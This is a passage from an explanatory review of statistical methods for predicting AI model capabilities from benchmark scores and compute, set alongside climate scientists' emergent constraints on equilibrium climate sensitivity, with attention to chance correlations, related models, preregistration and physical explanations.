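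They also connected capability to compute, much as Ruan and colleagues did, but with one slope for all families. They fitted the slope separately in three generations of Llama models and took the average, by which ten times the compute raises capability by about 0.39 units. They attributed the remaining improvement over time to better algorithms. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the three slopes differ so much that the estimate ranges from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall.

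The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same S-shaped curve and covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The current version replaces least squares with a Bayesian fit, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. This gives a range of plausible values for each model and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

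Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 points but different slopes. A model with 150 points should score 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Raising a model's score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore distinguishes better between models near 145 points, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

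Because Epoch estimates all the index values together, new results can slightly change an old model's value even when its own scores have not changed, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Values used as a predictor should therefore all come from the same version of the index.

A single number also cannot show that a model is unusually good at one kind of task. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than expected from their overall capability scores, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

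### Filling in a table of scores

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) allows for such specialities. Its method, BenchPress, starts from a table of scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, in which about 77 per cent of the cells are empty. It predicts all the missing scores at once, so any benchmark can be a predictor for one model and a target for another.

1. Convert each percentage score to a logit, then rescale each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
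2. Make a first guess for every cell from the model's average and the benchmark's average.
3. Give each model two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark two numbers, v₁ and v₂. Add u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ to the first guess.
4. Choose these numbers to fit the known scores. With the benchmark numbers held fixed, finding the model numbers is an ordinary regression with a penalty on large values, and vice versa, so BenchPress alternates between the two.
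5. Reverse the rescaling and the logit to get back to percentages.

The correction in step 3 accounts for models being better at some kinds of tasks than others. If u₁ is positive for a model that is strong at coding and v₁ is positive for coding benchmarks, their product raises the model's predicted coding scores. It lowers the same model's predicted scores on benchmarks with a negative v₁.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two numbers because the table seems to have about two dimensions. When they hid some of the known scores and reconstructed them with a related method, two factors gave the smallest error. Two factors also explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in blocks of the table with no empty cells. This is weaker evidence because the blocks are small. One has only six models, whose scores could not vary in more than five dimensions whatever their abilities. The full procedure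 predicted half of a model's known scores from the other half with a median error of 4.6 percentage points.

BenchPress can use whatever scores are available for a new model, whereas Ruan and colleagues' method needs a fixed set. But BenchPress can only predict scores on benchmarks already in the table, so a researcher with a new, expensive test would still have to run it on several models first.

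### The best score for a given compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate how good a model could become given its pretraining compute, whereas the other methods predict how a particular model will do. Developers can train the same pretrained model further in many ways, with widely varying results. Zhang and colleagues estimate the score that 98 per cent of the resulting models do not exceed. They predict this score from the logarithm of pretraining compute, not from benchmark scores.

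Their curve for this upper boundary is

q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−(a + b·log₁₀C)))

where y₀ is the lowest score on the curve and L is how far it can rise. Least squares would put the curve through the middle of the points. Zhang and colleagues instead use a smoothed version of a penalty that charges 0.98 for each point by which the curve falls below a model's score and 0.02 for each point by which it lies above. Underestimates cost 49 times as much, so the curve settles where only about 2 per cent of the models are above it.

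They fitted the curve to the scores of thousands of models on six benchmarks. For models pretrained with 10²⁴ operations, the boundary was 83 per cent on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54 per cent on a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 42 per cent on GPQA.

Compute alone is a poor predictor across families because some developers use it much less efficiently than others. These differences matter less for an upper boundary, since a badly trained model falls below the curve. But the boundary describes only what developers have achieved so far. A new model can exceed it if few models in the collection use the best training methods, or if someone finds a better method. The boundary for mathematics has continued to rise.

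Zhang and colleagues also repeated the principal component analysis on their own data. Three components again explained most of the variance (about 95 per cent), but only the first clearly rose with pretraining compute. A developer planning a larger model can therefore use compute to estimate its general ability with some confidence, but can predict its particular strengths much less reliably.

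## Searching many predictors with few models

A climate model produces thousands of quantities that could serve as predictors, from tropical humidity in July to the year-to-year variation in Arctic cloud, but only a few dozen climate models exist to test them on. Some candidates will correlate with ECS by chance, and a researcher who looks only at the best ones will find what seems to be a strong relationship.

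### How many strong correlations luck produces

Suppose 28 climate models are independent, and a predictor has nothing to do with ECS. The correlation between the two still won't be exactly zero. To find how surprising a correlation r is across n models, statisticians calculate

t = r·√((n − 2)/(1 − r²))

and look up t in a standard distribution. For r = 0.7 and n = 28, t is 5.0, and the chance of a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, is about 1 in 30,000. If someone had picked the predictor beforehand, luck would be a poor explanation.

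Someone who tried 41,741 unrelated predictors, however, should expect about 1.4 of them to pass 0.7. The expected number rises quickly as the number of independent models falls:

| Independent models | Chance that one unrelated predictor passes 0.7 | Expected number among 41,741 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1 in 30,000 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 1 in 7,100 | 6 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,700 | 25 |
| 10 | 1 in 41 | 1,010 |

These averages hold even when the predictors resemble one another, but the chance correlations then occur in clusters. Air temperatures at neighbouring heights vary in nearly the same way from model to model, so if one of them happens to correlate with ECS, the others will too. Most searches would find nothing, and a few would find dozens of strong correlations that all came from a single coincidence.

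Williamson and colleagues demonstrate chance correlations with imaginary climate models that only generate random numbers. Each model has 100 random variables, which makes 4,950 pairs to correlate. With five models, nearly a fifth of the pairs, or about 930, should have correlations stronger than 0.7. With 30 models, fewer than one pair should pass 0.7 on average, but about two dozen should still pass 0.5.

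Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, describe a larger version, with 43 models and 10,000 random outputs each. The strongest correlation between any two outputs is usually between 0.7 and 0.85, but this search covers 50 million pairs because the target can vary as well as the predictor. A researcher looking only for predictors of ECS would make about 10,000 comparisons, and the strongest correlation would typically be about 0.57. That is not far below the 0.67 that Brient and Schneider found for low clouds. If the researcher had tested only one predictor, a correlation of 0.57 would have a p-value below 1 in 10,000.

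### A search through 41,741 predictors

In *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining*, Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014) did such a search on 28 real CMIP5 models. They calculated the average, the year-to-year variation and the size of the seasonal cycle of each of 48 variables, over many combinations of latitude band, season and height, which gave them 41,741 candidate predictors of ECS. Researchers who had earlier searched the CMIP3 models tried about 1,700 combinations and struggled to establish whether their results were significant.

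They first tried a simple test, which they later rejected. They counted the predictors whose correlation with ECS was stronger than 0.7 in either direction. Then they repeated the count 1,000 times, each time replacing the 28 ECS values with new random numbers but leaving the predictors unchanged, which preserved the clumps of similar predictors. The count with the actual ECS values was higher than in 95 per cent of the random trials, which suggested that at least some of the strongest correlations were real.

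The test was wrong because it treated the 28 models as independent. Two models that are nearly copies have nearly the same ECS and nearly the same value of every predictor, so a predictor that matches one also matches the other. But the random trials gave the two copies unrelated ECS values, so a predictor had to match both by luck. This made strong correlations rarer in the random trials than they should have been, and the real count looked impressive by comparison.

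Caldwell and colleagues confirmed this by removing the most similar models one by one. The number of strong correlations with real ECS hardly changed at first, suggesting that the removed models had contributed little. They also cut the collection to 20 models and then added copies of the remaining ones. The copies did not change the real count, whereas in the random trials the count kept falling as related models were added. They concluded that the 28 models were equivalent to about 24 independent ones. With 24 models, the real count was roughly at the 95 per cent threshold.

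The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent models that would provide about as much evidence, is therefore 24. This small reduction from 28 raises the expected number of chance correlations about fourfold, from 1.4 to 6.

Their final test replaced the climate models with "meta-models", weighted combinations of the originals chosen to be independent of one another. Two near-copies, for example, could be replaced by their sum, which contains what they have in common, and their difference, which contains almost nothing and can be dropped. Caldwell and colleagues found the combinations for 28 models by principal component analysis, the technique that Ruan and colleagues later applied to benchmark scores. Caldwell's team used the same weights to combine the ECS values and the values of every predictor, then counted strong correlations across the meta-models.

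Nobody knows exactly how many independent models there are, so the test was repeated for every reasonable number. The real count of significant relationships was always below the 95 per cent threshold from 1,000 random trials, so chance could explain all 41,741 relationships.

Some of them could still be real. The test compares the total number of strong correlations with the number expected from luck, so it could easily miss one real relationship among several lucky ones. It also excludes weaker relationships, which Caldwell and colleagues consider more plausible, since a very strong one would mean that a single aspect of today's climate accounts for most of the differences in warming. Brient and Schneider's cloud predictor would have fallen just short of 0.7. It also measures how one variable responds to another, and Caldwell and colleagues didn't search quantities of that kind.

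They suggest treating the strongest correlations as candidates that each still need a physical explanation. If a physical explanation prompted the test, they consider an ordinary t-test sufficient.

### Choices made after seeing the data

A researcher can also search without meaning to. Suppose a climate scientist thinks cloud cover might predict ECS. They could reasonably measure it in any of five regions, four seasons and three periods of years, using all the models, one from each modelling centre, or only those with realistic clouds. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 versions of the same idea. The versions overlap, so they amount to fewer than 180 independent tests. But even if they are equivalent to only 20, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 when cloud cover is unrelated to ECS.

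Looking at a plot and deciding that summer seems the most relevant season has much the same effect as trying all 180, because different noise in the data would have led to a different choice. Williamson and colleagues warn that rainfall gives researchers particular freedom of this kind, since they can study anything from short downpours to changes over decades. They also warn against switching to a one-sided test, which halves the p-value, and against stopping data collection as soon as a result becomes significant.

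The choice of models can matter as much as the choice of predictor. One proposed relationship in CMIP3 linked ECS to the energy balance of the Southern Hemisphere. According to Williamson and colleagues, it appeared in CMIP5 only among models with unrealistic clouds in the southern subtropics. An analyst could have reported a relationship or none, depending on which models they judged worth including.

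Selection continues when researchers decide what to publish. One scientist told Williamson and Sansom that "nobody publishes an emergent constraint that doesn't correlate". If twenty groups each test one useless predictor, a reader may see only the one that correlated by chance. Its p-value would be correct for that group's analysis but misleading about the field as a whole. Williamson and Sansom argue that nobody should make predictions from a relationship found only by searching, even with generous error bars. Widening the error bars would not change the central estimate, which would still be based on a chance correlation.

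### Analysts' choices and related models in AI

AI researchers usually choose from dozens of benchmarks, far fewer than 41,741, but their calculations involve more decisions. Suppose an analyst starts with Ruan and colleagues' eight benchmarks and can use all of them or leave any one out. The analyst can also keep one to four principal components, fit a straight line or an S-shaped curve, use either of two compute cutoffs to separate the fitted models from the test models, and include or exclude models trained mainly on code. These choices give 9 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 288 versions of the calculation.

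Ruan and colleagues made some of these decisions after seeing results. On arithmetic tasks, their usual cutoff left many models with nearly perfect scores in the fit, so they lowered it to a quarter and removed GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from the predictors. Both changes made the prediction harder, so they are no cause for suspicion. The choice of three components is more of a problem. They kept three partly because that number gave the best predictions in most experiments, so they used results on the test models to help choose the method being tested. The reported errors are therefore probably a little too small.

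They also published results for other numbers of components and for a range of cutoffs. On the tasks where ability seems to appear suddenly, three components predicted better than training compute in seven of eight comparisons across those cutoffs, so the main finding doesn't depend on one favorable version of the analysis.

Searching also usually causes a different problem in AI. Better language models tend to do better on most benchmarks, so few predictors are completely unrelated to the outcome. An analyst is less likely to find a relationship where none exists than to overestimate how accurate the chosen version will be on new models.

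Related models are at least as common in AI as in climate science. Ruan and colleagues' 77 models come from only 21 families, and some of those families are related. CodeLlama, for instance, is Llama-2 trained further on code. The 47 models used for fitting come from 15 families, and 16 of the 47 are Pythia or OPT models.

Statisticians who survey people in groups, such as pupils in schools, have a rough formula for the effective sample size:

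n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the number of models, m is the average number in a family, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two models from the same family. If ρ is 0, the 77 models are equivalent to 77 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 33, and if it is 1, to only 21, one for each family. The formula applies to averages over groups of equal size, so it gives only a rough estimate for a regression.

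Extra models from the same family help show how the target rises with benchmark scores within that family. Eight sizes of Pythia show this curve in detail, but they provide little more evidence than one or two would that it fits other families, because anything unusual about Pythia's training data affects them all. The number of families therefore limits how well anyone can test whether the same curve fits across families.

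### Six systems in the right order

A recent AI study had far fewer systems to compare. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems learn to control a simulated two-armed robot. After each attempt at a task, the system received a score and a reason for any failure, then revised its code, tools and notes before trying again, for up to 17 rounds. The model's parameters stayed fixed. Li and colleagues call this process physical recursive self-improvement.

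They compared six systems on 18 tasks, including stacking blocks and plugging in a charger. Four of the systems came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. To predict their performance, Li and colleagues collected 17 public benchmark scores for each, ranked the systems on every benchmark, and averaged the ranks in four groups: spatial reasoning, perception, coding and the use of tools. The average of the four groups put all six systems in the right order for the best score they reached:

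| System | Best average score over 18 tasks | Average score in round 17 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.869 | 0.842 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.728 | 0.689 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.708 | 0.700 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.472 | 0.472 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.104 | 0.104 |

Six systems can be ranked in 720 different orders, so a single useless predictor chosen in advance would have a 1 in 720 chance of getting the order exactly right. An exact match is therefore strong evidence against pure luck if Li and colleagues chose the benchmarks, the groups and the outcome before seeing the robot results. They report fixing the tasks' difficulty levels in advance, but do not report doing so for the benchmarks. They collected the benchmark scores on 15 October 2026, five days before the date on the paper.

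The 17 scores include five individual tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, instead of its overall score. There are 131,071 ways to select one or more of the 17 scores. Most selections would rank the models similarly, so the number of independent attempts is much smaller. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one perfect order by luck would be about 3 per cent, and with 500 it would be about 50 per cent.

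The accuracy of the prediction also depends on which score is used as the outcome. GPT-6.1 Sol's best score was higher than Claude Sonnet 5.5's, but by round 17 GPT-6.1 Sol had fallen slightly behind. If Li and colleagues had used the final score instead of the best one, the same prediction would have put one pair in the wrong order. The systems in second to fourth place are within 0.036 of each other, and a single task is worth up to 0.056, so a second run could easily change their order.

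An informed guess is a more useful comparison than a random order. Someone with no benchmark scores might still guess that Opus would beat Sonnet, that later versions of Sol would beat earlier ones, and that Astra, OpenAI's strongest line, would beat them all. Only 15 of the 720 possible orders agree with those guesses, so picking one of the 15 at random would give the correct order 1 time in 15. Getting the order right is therefore much weaker evidence that the benchmark scores added anything than a 1 in 720 chance would suggest.

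Li and colleagues also took each pair of the six systems and predicted which would reach half of its total improvement first, using a formula fitted to the other four. They got all 15 pairs right, but each system appears in five pairs, so this is far weaker evidence than 15 independent successes would be.

With only six systems, even the strongest correlations that Li and colleagues found were not significant after correction for multiple tests. They compared the four groups of benchmarks with five measures of performance, making 20 rank correlations. The strongest were 0.94, which means that the two rankings of the six systems differ only by a swap of one neighbouring pair. Of the 720 possible orders, 12 match at least this closely, counting matches to the reversed ranking, so the p-value is about 0.017. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false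 positives among the results called significant. Three of the 20 correlations were this strong, so the corrected value is 0.017 × 20/3, or 0.11, above the usual limit of 0.05.

Two of those three are the same result, because the score attained and the share of early failures overcome rank the six systems identically. Perception had a correlation of 0.94 with both. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent validation and describe their predictions as hypotheses.

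### Registered predictions and held-out families

The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of predictors tried. With 41,741 predictors, a correlation then has to exceed about 0.78 across 28 independent models, or 0.82 across 24. This rule is too strict when many predictors are nearly the same, so Caldwell and colleagues instead compared the whole archive with random trials. Any correction requires knowing what the researcher tried, but researchers don't keep a full record of the seasons, cutoffs and benchmarks they considered and dropped.

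Testing on new data avoids the need to count how many predictors were tried. Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025), in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, recommend that climate scientists adopt this practice from machine learning and judge each relationship by its predictions for data outside the fit. But if an analyst sets aside language models at random, most of them will have close relatives in the fit, and the test will show little about how well the relationship predicts a new family.

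Ruan and colleagues held out the models with the most training compute for testing, which is a good test of whether the curve extends to stronger models. But by their list, the fit includes smaller models from the same families as 17 of the 30 test models. A stricter test would leave out one family at a time, fit the curve to the others, and predict the missing family. Climate scientists can do the same by leaving out one modelling centre at a time.

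Even a held-out family can influence the analysis if the researcher has already seen its results. Preregistration, which means publishing the prediction before the data exist, prevents this. In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published 11 fitted formulas with every weight fixed and promised to check their predictions four months later. By September they had 20 new models from eight families, and the registered predictions they tested were mostly reasonable. Researchers can still choose which new models to test or draw attention to the formulas that did best, unless the registered plan also settles those choices.

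Climate scientists can also register predictions if they concern a relationship among models and not the Earth itself. *Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints* (2018) proposes deriving the relationship from a simple theory before looking for it in the complex models. This works best if the researchers haven't already seen those models' results. Otherwise they have to wait for the next CMIP generation to test the relationship, which takes years, and the new models may reuse code from the last generation.

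In AI, even one new system provides a test. If Li and colleagues published its predicted place in their ranking before testing it, a useless predictor would be right 1 time in 7. It would place three new systems in succession correctly only 1 time in 504 (7 × 8 × 9). That is slightly weaker evidence than 1 in 720, but no earlier search through benchmarks could have produced it.

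## Physical explanations for climate relationships

Climate scientists may wait years for new models on which to test a relationship, so they usually ask first whether physics can explain it. A physical explanation makes it less likely that the correlation is due to chance. It also helps because a relationship can be real among the models and still not apply to the Earth, a problem that more models would not solve.

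The link between ECS and the energy balance of the Southern Hemisphere may be an example. *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* (Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein, 2017) reviews its history. The original explanation was that most models had too few clouds over the Southern Ocean, which left room for more to form as the climate warmed, and the extra clouds would limit the warming. Models with more realistic clouds had less room and should therefore warm more. Later work found that the correlation came just as much from clouds in the subtropics. The link between the two regions seems to come from tuning, in which modellers adjust uncertain settings until a model matches observations such as the total sunlight reflected. A model with too little cloud in one region then needs too much in another. The real climate is not tuned, so it need not share this pattern.

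Williamson and colleagues want an explanation to start from a simplified theory that predicts the form of the relationship and rests on assumptions that scientists can test separately. The explanation for Brient and Schneider's cloud predictor partly meets this standard. Detailed simulations of small areas of cloud suggest that a warmer sea sends more moisture up through the cloud layer, which strengthens the mixing at the cloud top. This mixing pulls in dry air from above and thins the cloud. The process is much faster than the monthly changes that satellites record, so clouds should respond in the same way to a warm month and a warm century. But Caldwell and colleagues point out that scientists still had to show that the same process explains the behaviour of climate models, whose grid cells are much larger.

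### From a proposed constraint to a confirmed one

*Progressing Emergent Constraints on Future Climate Change* (Hall, Cox and colleagues, 2019) lists nearly three dozen published constraints and suggests grading them by the evidence for a mechanism behind the relationship. It calls a strong correlation without a good explanation only a "proposed" constraint. Its example is a link between ECS and a common error in climate models, a second belt of heavy tropical rain in the south-east Pacific. Many processes affect both quantities, and nothing obvious connects them.

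A constraint is somewhat more credible when it has a plausible mechanism. In the CMIP5 models, for instance, clouds outside the tropics become brighter in warm spells, and the models in which they brighten most also show the most brightening under long-term warming. The proposed mechanism is that warmth turns cloud ice into liquid droplets, which are smaller and less likely to fall as rain or snow. Cloud observations already supported this idea, but at first nobody had shown that the process occurred in the models.

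To verify a mechanism, researchers either trace its steps through the models' output or derive the relationship from simplified equations. They have traced the steps for snow, and later studies did similar work on cloud brightening.

Hall and colleagues also count a constraint's success on a new set of models as evidence of a mechanism, even if nobody knows what the mechanism is. They consider failure on new models a strong sign that the constraint cannot be confirmed.

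They expect that no constraint will ever be completely confirmed in practice, and a constraint can lose credibility if later work finds a flaw. Constraints are easiest to verify when the predictor and the target involve the same feedback, as they do for snow, and much harder to verify when the target is ECS.

### Splitting a correlation into feedbacks

Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein developed a way to check the explanations of 19 published constraints on ECS. If low clouds are supposed to explain a predictor's correlation with ECS, that correlation should come mainly from differences in how the models' clouds respond to warming.

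A model's ECS depends on its forcing, which is the extra energy the planet absorbs when carbon dioxide doubles, and on its feedbacks. Caldwell and colleagues approximate each model's departure from the average ECS as a sum of terms T_j. One term represents the forcing and the others represent individual feedbacks, such as those from water vapour, snow and ice, and clouds. Two further terms collect the errors of the approximation. Because the terms add up to ECS, the correlation between a predictor X and ECS also splits into a sum:

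corr(X, ECS) = Σ_j [σ(T_j) / σ(ECS)] · corr(X, T_j)

Here σ is the standard deviation across the models. The ratio in square brackets is a weight, which is large if the models differ a lot in that term. In CMIP5 the average weight is 1.22 for clouds, 0.62 for forcing and 0.32 for snow and ice. The cloud weight can exceed 1 because other terms partly cancel the effect of clouds.

The table gives the split for three predictors in CMIP5, with signs chosen so that all the total correlations are positive.

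| Predictor | Correlation with ECS | From clouds | From forcing | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in sunlight reflected by tropical low clouds (Brient and Schneider) | 0.71 | 0.87 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Mixing of air between the lowest layer and the one above, over tropical oceans | 0.40 | 0.46 | −0.15 | 0.09 |
| Southern limit of the tropical air circulation | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

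The correlations for all three predictors come mainly from clouds, as their explanations require. Caldwell and colleagues then repeated the calculation for each grid cell to see where the correlation arose. The third predictor's correlation should come from clouds between about 28° and 48° S, where clearer subtropical skies replace cloudier mid-latitude ones as the tropical circulation expands. That band contributed, but other regions contributed more, so the researchers judged the constraint uncertain.

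They considered four of the 19 constraints credible: the first two in the table and two others that also concern low clouds. They rejected six because the correlation came from an unexpected source or did not hold in another generation of models. Another six had no explanation clear enough to test, and they were unsure about the remaining three.

A strong correlation was not enough for a predictor to pass. One rejected predictor had a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.40 for the mixing measure in the table. This predictor was the sum of that measure and a second mixing measure, whose correlation in CMIP5 came mainly from terms other than the expected cloud feedback.

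The four predictors rated "credible" are still uncertain. One uses the share of tropical low clouds that stay very close to the surface. Its correlation with ECS was 0.38 across all 21 models, but only 0.05 across those that passed a check on the accuracy of the feedback calculation. Even for Brient and Schneider's predictor, clouds near the equator, where air rises, contributed more than expected from its physical explanation. Caldwell and colleagues call all their verdicts tentative because the samples are small.

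### Many predictors and one cloud feedback

The shortwave cloud feedback, the part of the cloud feedback that involves reflected sunlight, varies so much between models that it accounts for most of the spread in ECS. A predictor that correlates strongly with ECS is therefore likely to correlate with this feedback too, whatever physical explanation its discoverers proposed.

The predictors therefore tend to correlate with one another. Caldwell and colleagues compared them in pairs and found 64 significant correlations, when they would have expected about 15 by chance. Some correlation is inevitable because researchers chose all these predictors for their correlation with ECS. If two predictors each correlate with ECS at 0.7 and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.49. But this cannot explain the whole pattern, because the predictors that correlated best with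 ECS were not much more likely than the others to correlate with one another.

This affects how much confidence to place in several studies that agree. Suppose four constraints each estimate ECS with a standard deviation of 0.6 K. If their errors are independent, the average of the four estimates has a standard deviation of 0.3 K. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the average has a standard deviation of 0.55 K, which is only slightly better than a single estimate.

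All four credible constraints imply a higher ECS than the CMIP5 model average. Two have the same physical explanation, and three correlate significantly with one another, so together they provide less evidence for a high ECS than four independent constraints would. But many processes affect tropical low clouds, and the four may capture different ones. Caldwell and colleagues therefore did not combine them into a single estimate.

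A constraint on one process can also imply a high ECS while a constraint on another implies a low one. Caldwell and colleagues see no contradiction in this, but Hall and colleagues would take it as a sign that neither constraint is confirmed. Both papers recommend constraining the individual feedbacks first, which avoids treating an estimate of one feedback as an estimate of the total.

### Temperature variability in a one-box climate

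Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018), in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*, developed a constraint on ECS from a theory that does not involve clouds. They argued that a planet's response to small random disturbances should indicate how much it will warm when carbon dioxide doubles. Physicists call this kind of link the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, and Einstein used a version of it to study the jittering of particles in a fluid.

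The theory treats the climate as a single box of heat:

C · dT/dt = Q − λT

T is the departure of global temperature from its long-term average, and C is the heat needed to warm the box by one degree. Q is a random energy input that varies from year to year, and λ is the extra energy the planet loses for each degree of warming. When carbon dioxide doubles, the planet warms until the extra loss equals the forcing F, so ECS = F/λ. A planet with a small λ loses extra heat slowly, so it has a high ECS, and its random warm and cold spells are larger and last longer.

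Two properties of the temperature record measure this behaviour. One is the standard deviation σ_T. The other is α, the correlation between one year's temperature and the next. If Q has standard deviation σ_Q and is unrelated from one moment to the next, the solution of the equation gives

σ_T² = σ_Q² / (2λC) and α = exp(−λ/C)

with time in years. Neither property is enough to find λ, because both also depend on the heat capacity C. Cox and colleagues combined them into a quantity called Ψ (psi), in which C cancels:

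Ψ = σ_T / √(−ln α) = σ_Q / (√2 · λ)

Substituting λ = F/ECS gives

ECS = √2 · (F/σ_Q) · Ψ

ECS should therefore be proportional to Ψ, which can be calculated from a temperature record. The ratio F/σ_Q averages 8.7 across the models, so the predicted slope is 8.7 × √2, or about 12.2. Suppose two planets both have a σ_T of 0.1 K, but the second takes longer to recover from temperature swings, so α is 0.5 on the first and 0.8 on the second. Their values of Ψ are then 0.12 and 0.21 K, and the theory gives an ECS of 1.5 K for the first and 2.6 K for the second.

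Cox and colleagues tested the prediction on 16 CMIP5 models, one from each modelling centre. They divided global temperatures from 1880 to 2016 into overlapping 55-year windows and subtracted a straight-line trend from each to remove the long-term warming. They calculated Ψ in every window and averaged the results. Across the models, the fitted slope was 12.1, almost exactly as predicted. The observed temperatures gave an ECS of 2.8 ± 0.6 K, with a two-in-three chance that the true value lies in that range and less than a 1 per cent chance that it exceeds 4.5 K.

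Cox and colleagues chose the 55-year window partly because it gave the narrowest range of ECS, and other windows gave slopes farther from the prediction. This makes the close match in slopes less impressive. However, the central estimate of ECS changed little with the window, so the choice mainly affected the precision.

Caldwell and colleagues' test was hard to apply to the theory, because the theory concerns the total of all feedbacks rather than any single one. They found that the correlation between Ψ and ECS came mostly from the shortwave cloud feedback. This is compatible with the theory, because Ψ depends on λ, and clouds cause most of the differences in λ between models. But it also means the constraint is not independent of constraints based on clouds.

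### Forced warming and the deep ocean

The derivation assumes that removing the trend leaves only random fluctuations. The real record also reflects volcanic eruptions, air pollution and greenhouse gases, and subtracting a straight-line trend does not remove all of their effects. Three groups of critics addressed this problem. *Assumptions for emergent constraints* (Brown, Stolpe and Caldeira, 2018) compared three ways of isolating the random fluctuations. Rypdal, Fredriksen and colleagues titled the preprint of their comment *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity is an artefact of historical forcing*.

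In *Climate constraint reflects forced signal*, Po-Chedley, Proistosescu and colleagues (2018) tested the relationship in control runs, which are simulations with no changes in greenhouse gases, pollution, volcanoes or the Sun. Ψ correlated with ECS in these runs too (r = 0.80), which supports the theory's central claim. But the slope was different, and putting the observed Ψ into the new relationship gave a 95 per cent range of 2.6 to 5.4 K, compared with 1.6 to 4.0 K in the original study. The observed Ψ includes some forced changes and the control runs do not, so the higher range is not a better estimate. But it shows that the original, lower estimate depends on how the models responded to historical forcing.

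They also drew random 137-year segments from the control runs to match the length of the temperature record. Only about 7 per cent of these gave a correlation as strong as the original 0.77. Random variability alone rarely produces such a tight relationship in a record this short, so forced changes probably strengthened it. When Po-Chedley and colleagues used only temperatures from before 1963, the central estimate of ECS rose to 3.3 K.

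The choice of models also mattered. Adding six models reduced the share of variance in ECS that Ψ explained from 59 to 42 per cent. Cox and colleagues had left them out to keep one model per centre, but the critics found that models from the same centre often differed widely in both Ψ and ECS. In their original paper, Cox and colleagues had tried all 39 available simulations and obtained a slightly weaker relationship but a very similar estimate.

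In *Cox et al. reply*, Cox, Williamson and colleagues (2018) argued that forcing shared by all the models should make the relationship tighter. The companion paper *Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints* adds that stronger forcing should make the slope shallower, which agrees with the difference between the historical and control runs. This defends the correlation, but if part of Ψ is a response to volcanoes and pollution, the estimate relies on the models having received roughly the same forcing as the Earth, and the effect of past pollution is quite uncertain.

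Another objection is that a single box leaves out the deep ocean. *Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints* therefore adds a second box, which takes heat from the surface at a rate of γ for each degree of temperature difference between them. Fitted to CMIP5 models, the surface typically adjusts in about four years and the deep ocean in about 250. ECS is then no longer exactly proportional to Ψ. For the fitted values, the approximate solution can be written as

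Ψ ≈ σ_Q / (√2 · (λ + γ))

A warm surface now loses heat both to space and to the deep ocean, but only the loss to space determines ECS. In the 16 models, λ ranges from 0.6 to 1.8 watts per square metre per degree. If γ were 0.8 in all of them, this threefold range in λ would produce less than a twofold range in Ψ. The effect is worst at high sensitivities, where lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.6 raises ECS by half but Ψ by only about a fifth, so a small error in Ψ produces a large error in ECS. Temperature variability is therefore poorly suited to supporting the original study's most striking claim, that a high ECS can be ruled out.

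The companion paper replies that a straight line is still a very good approximation for the CMIP5 models. The factor that converts Ψ into ECS differs from model to model, but it has almost no correlation with ECS (r = 0.03), so it adds scatter without making the relationship curved. The theory does not imply this lack of correlation, so another set of models could behave differently. The relationship between Ψ and ECS did weaken in CMIP6.

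### Prediction tests and unexplained leads

Experts can thus disagree about what produces a correlation even when the constraint has an explicit theory. Nowack and Watson-Parris argue that a plausible mechanism is not enough, because researchers naturally focus on the predictors that perform best, which exaggerates the relationship even when the mechanism is real. They would therefore add tests on new data to the physical argument.

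They recommend an approach called controlling-factor analysis, which learns from changes over time within each model instead of from differences between models. For clouds, it works as follows:

1. Take a model's simulation of the recent past and learn how the effect of clouds on the energy balance at each place depends on conditions in the surrounding region, mainly surface temperature and the stability of the air.
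2. Test the fitted relationship on months or years left out of the fit.
3. Take the same model's simulation with quadrupled carbon dioxide, and use its changes in temperature and stability to predict the cloud feedback.
4. Compare the prediction with the feedback that the model actually produced.

Across 52 models, global cloud feedbacks predicted from changes in temperature and stability had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' actual feedbacks. Researchers can learn the same relationship from satellite data and apply it to the changes each model projects. Monthly data provide far more examples than a few dozen models, so the method can use many more variables without fitting noise.

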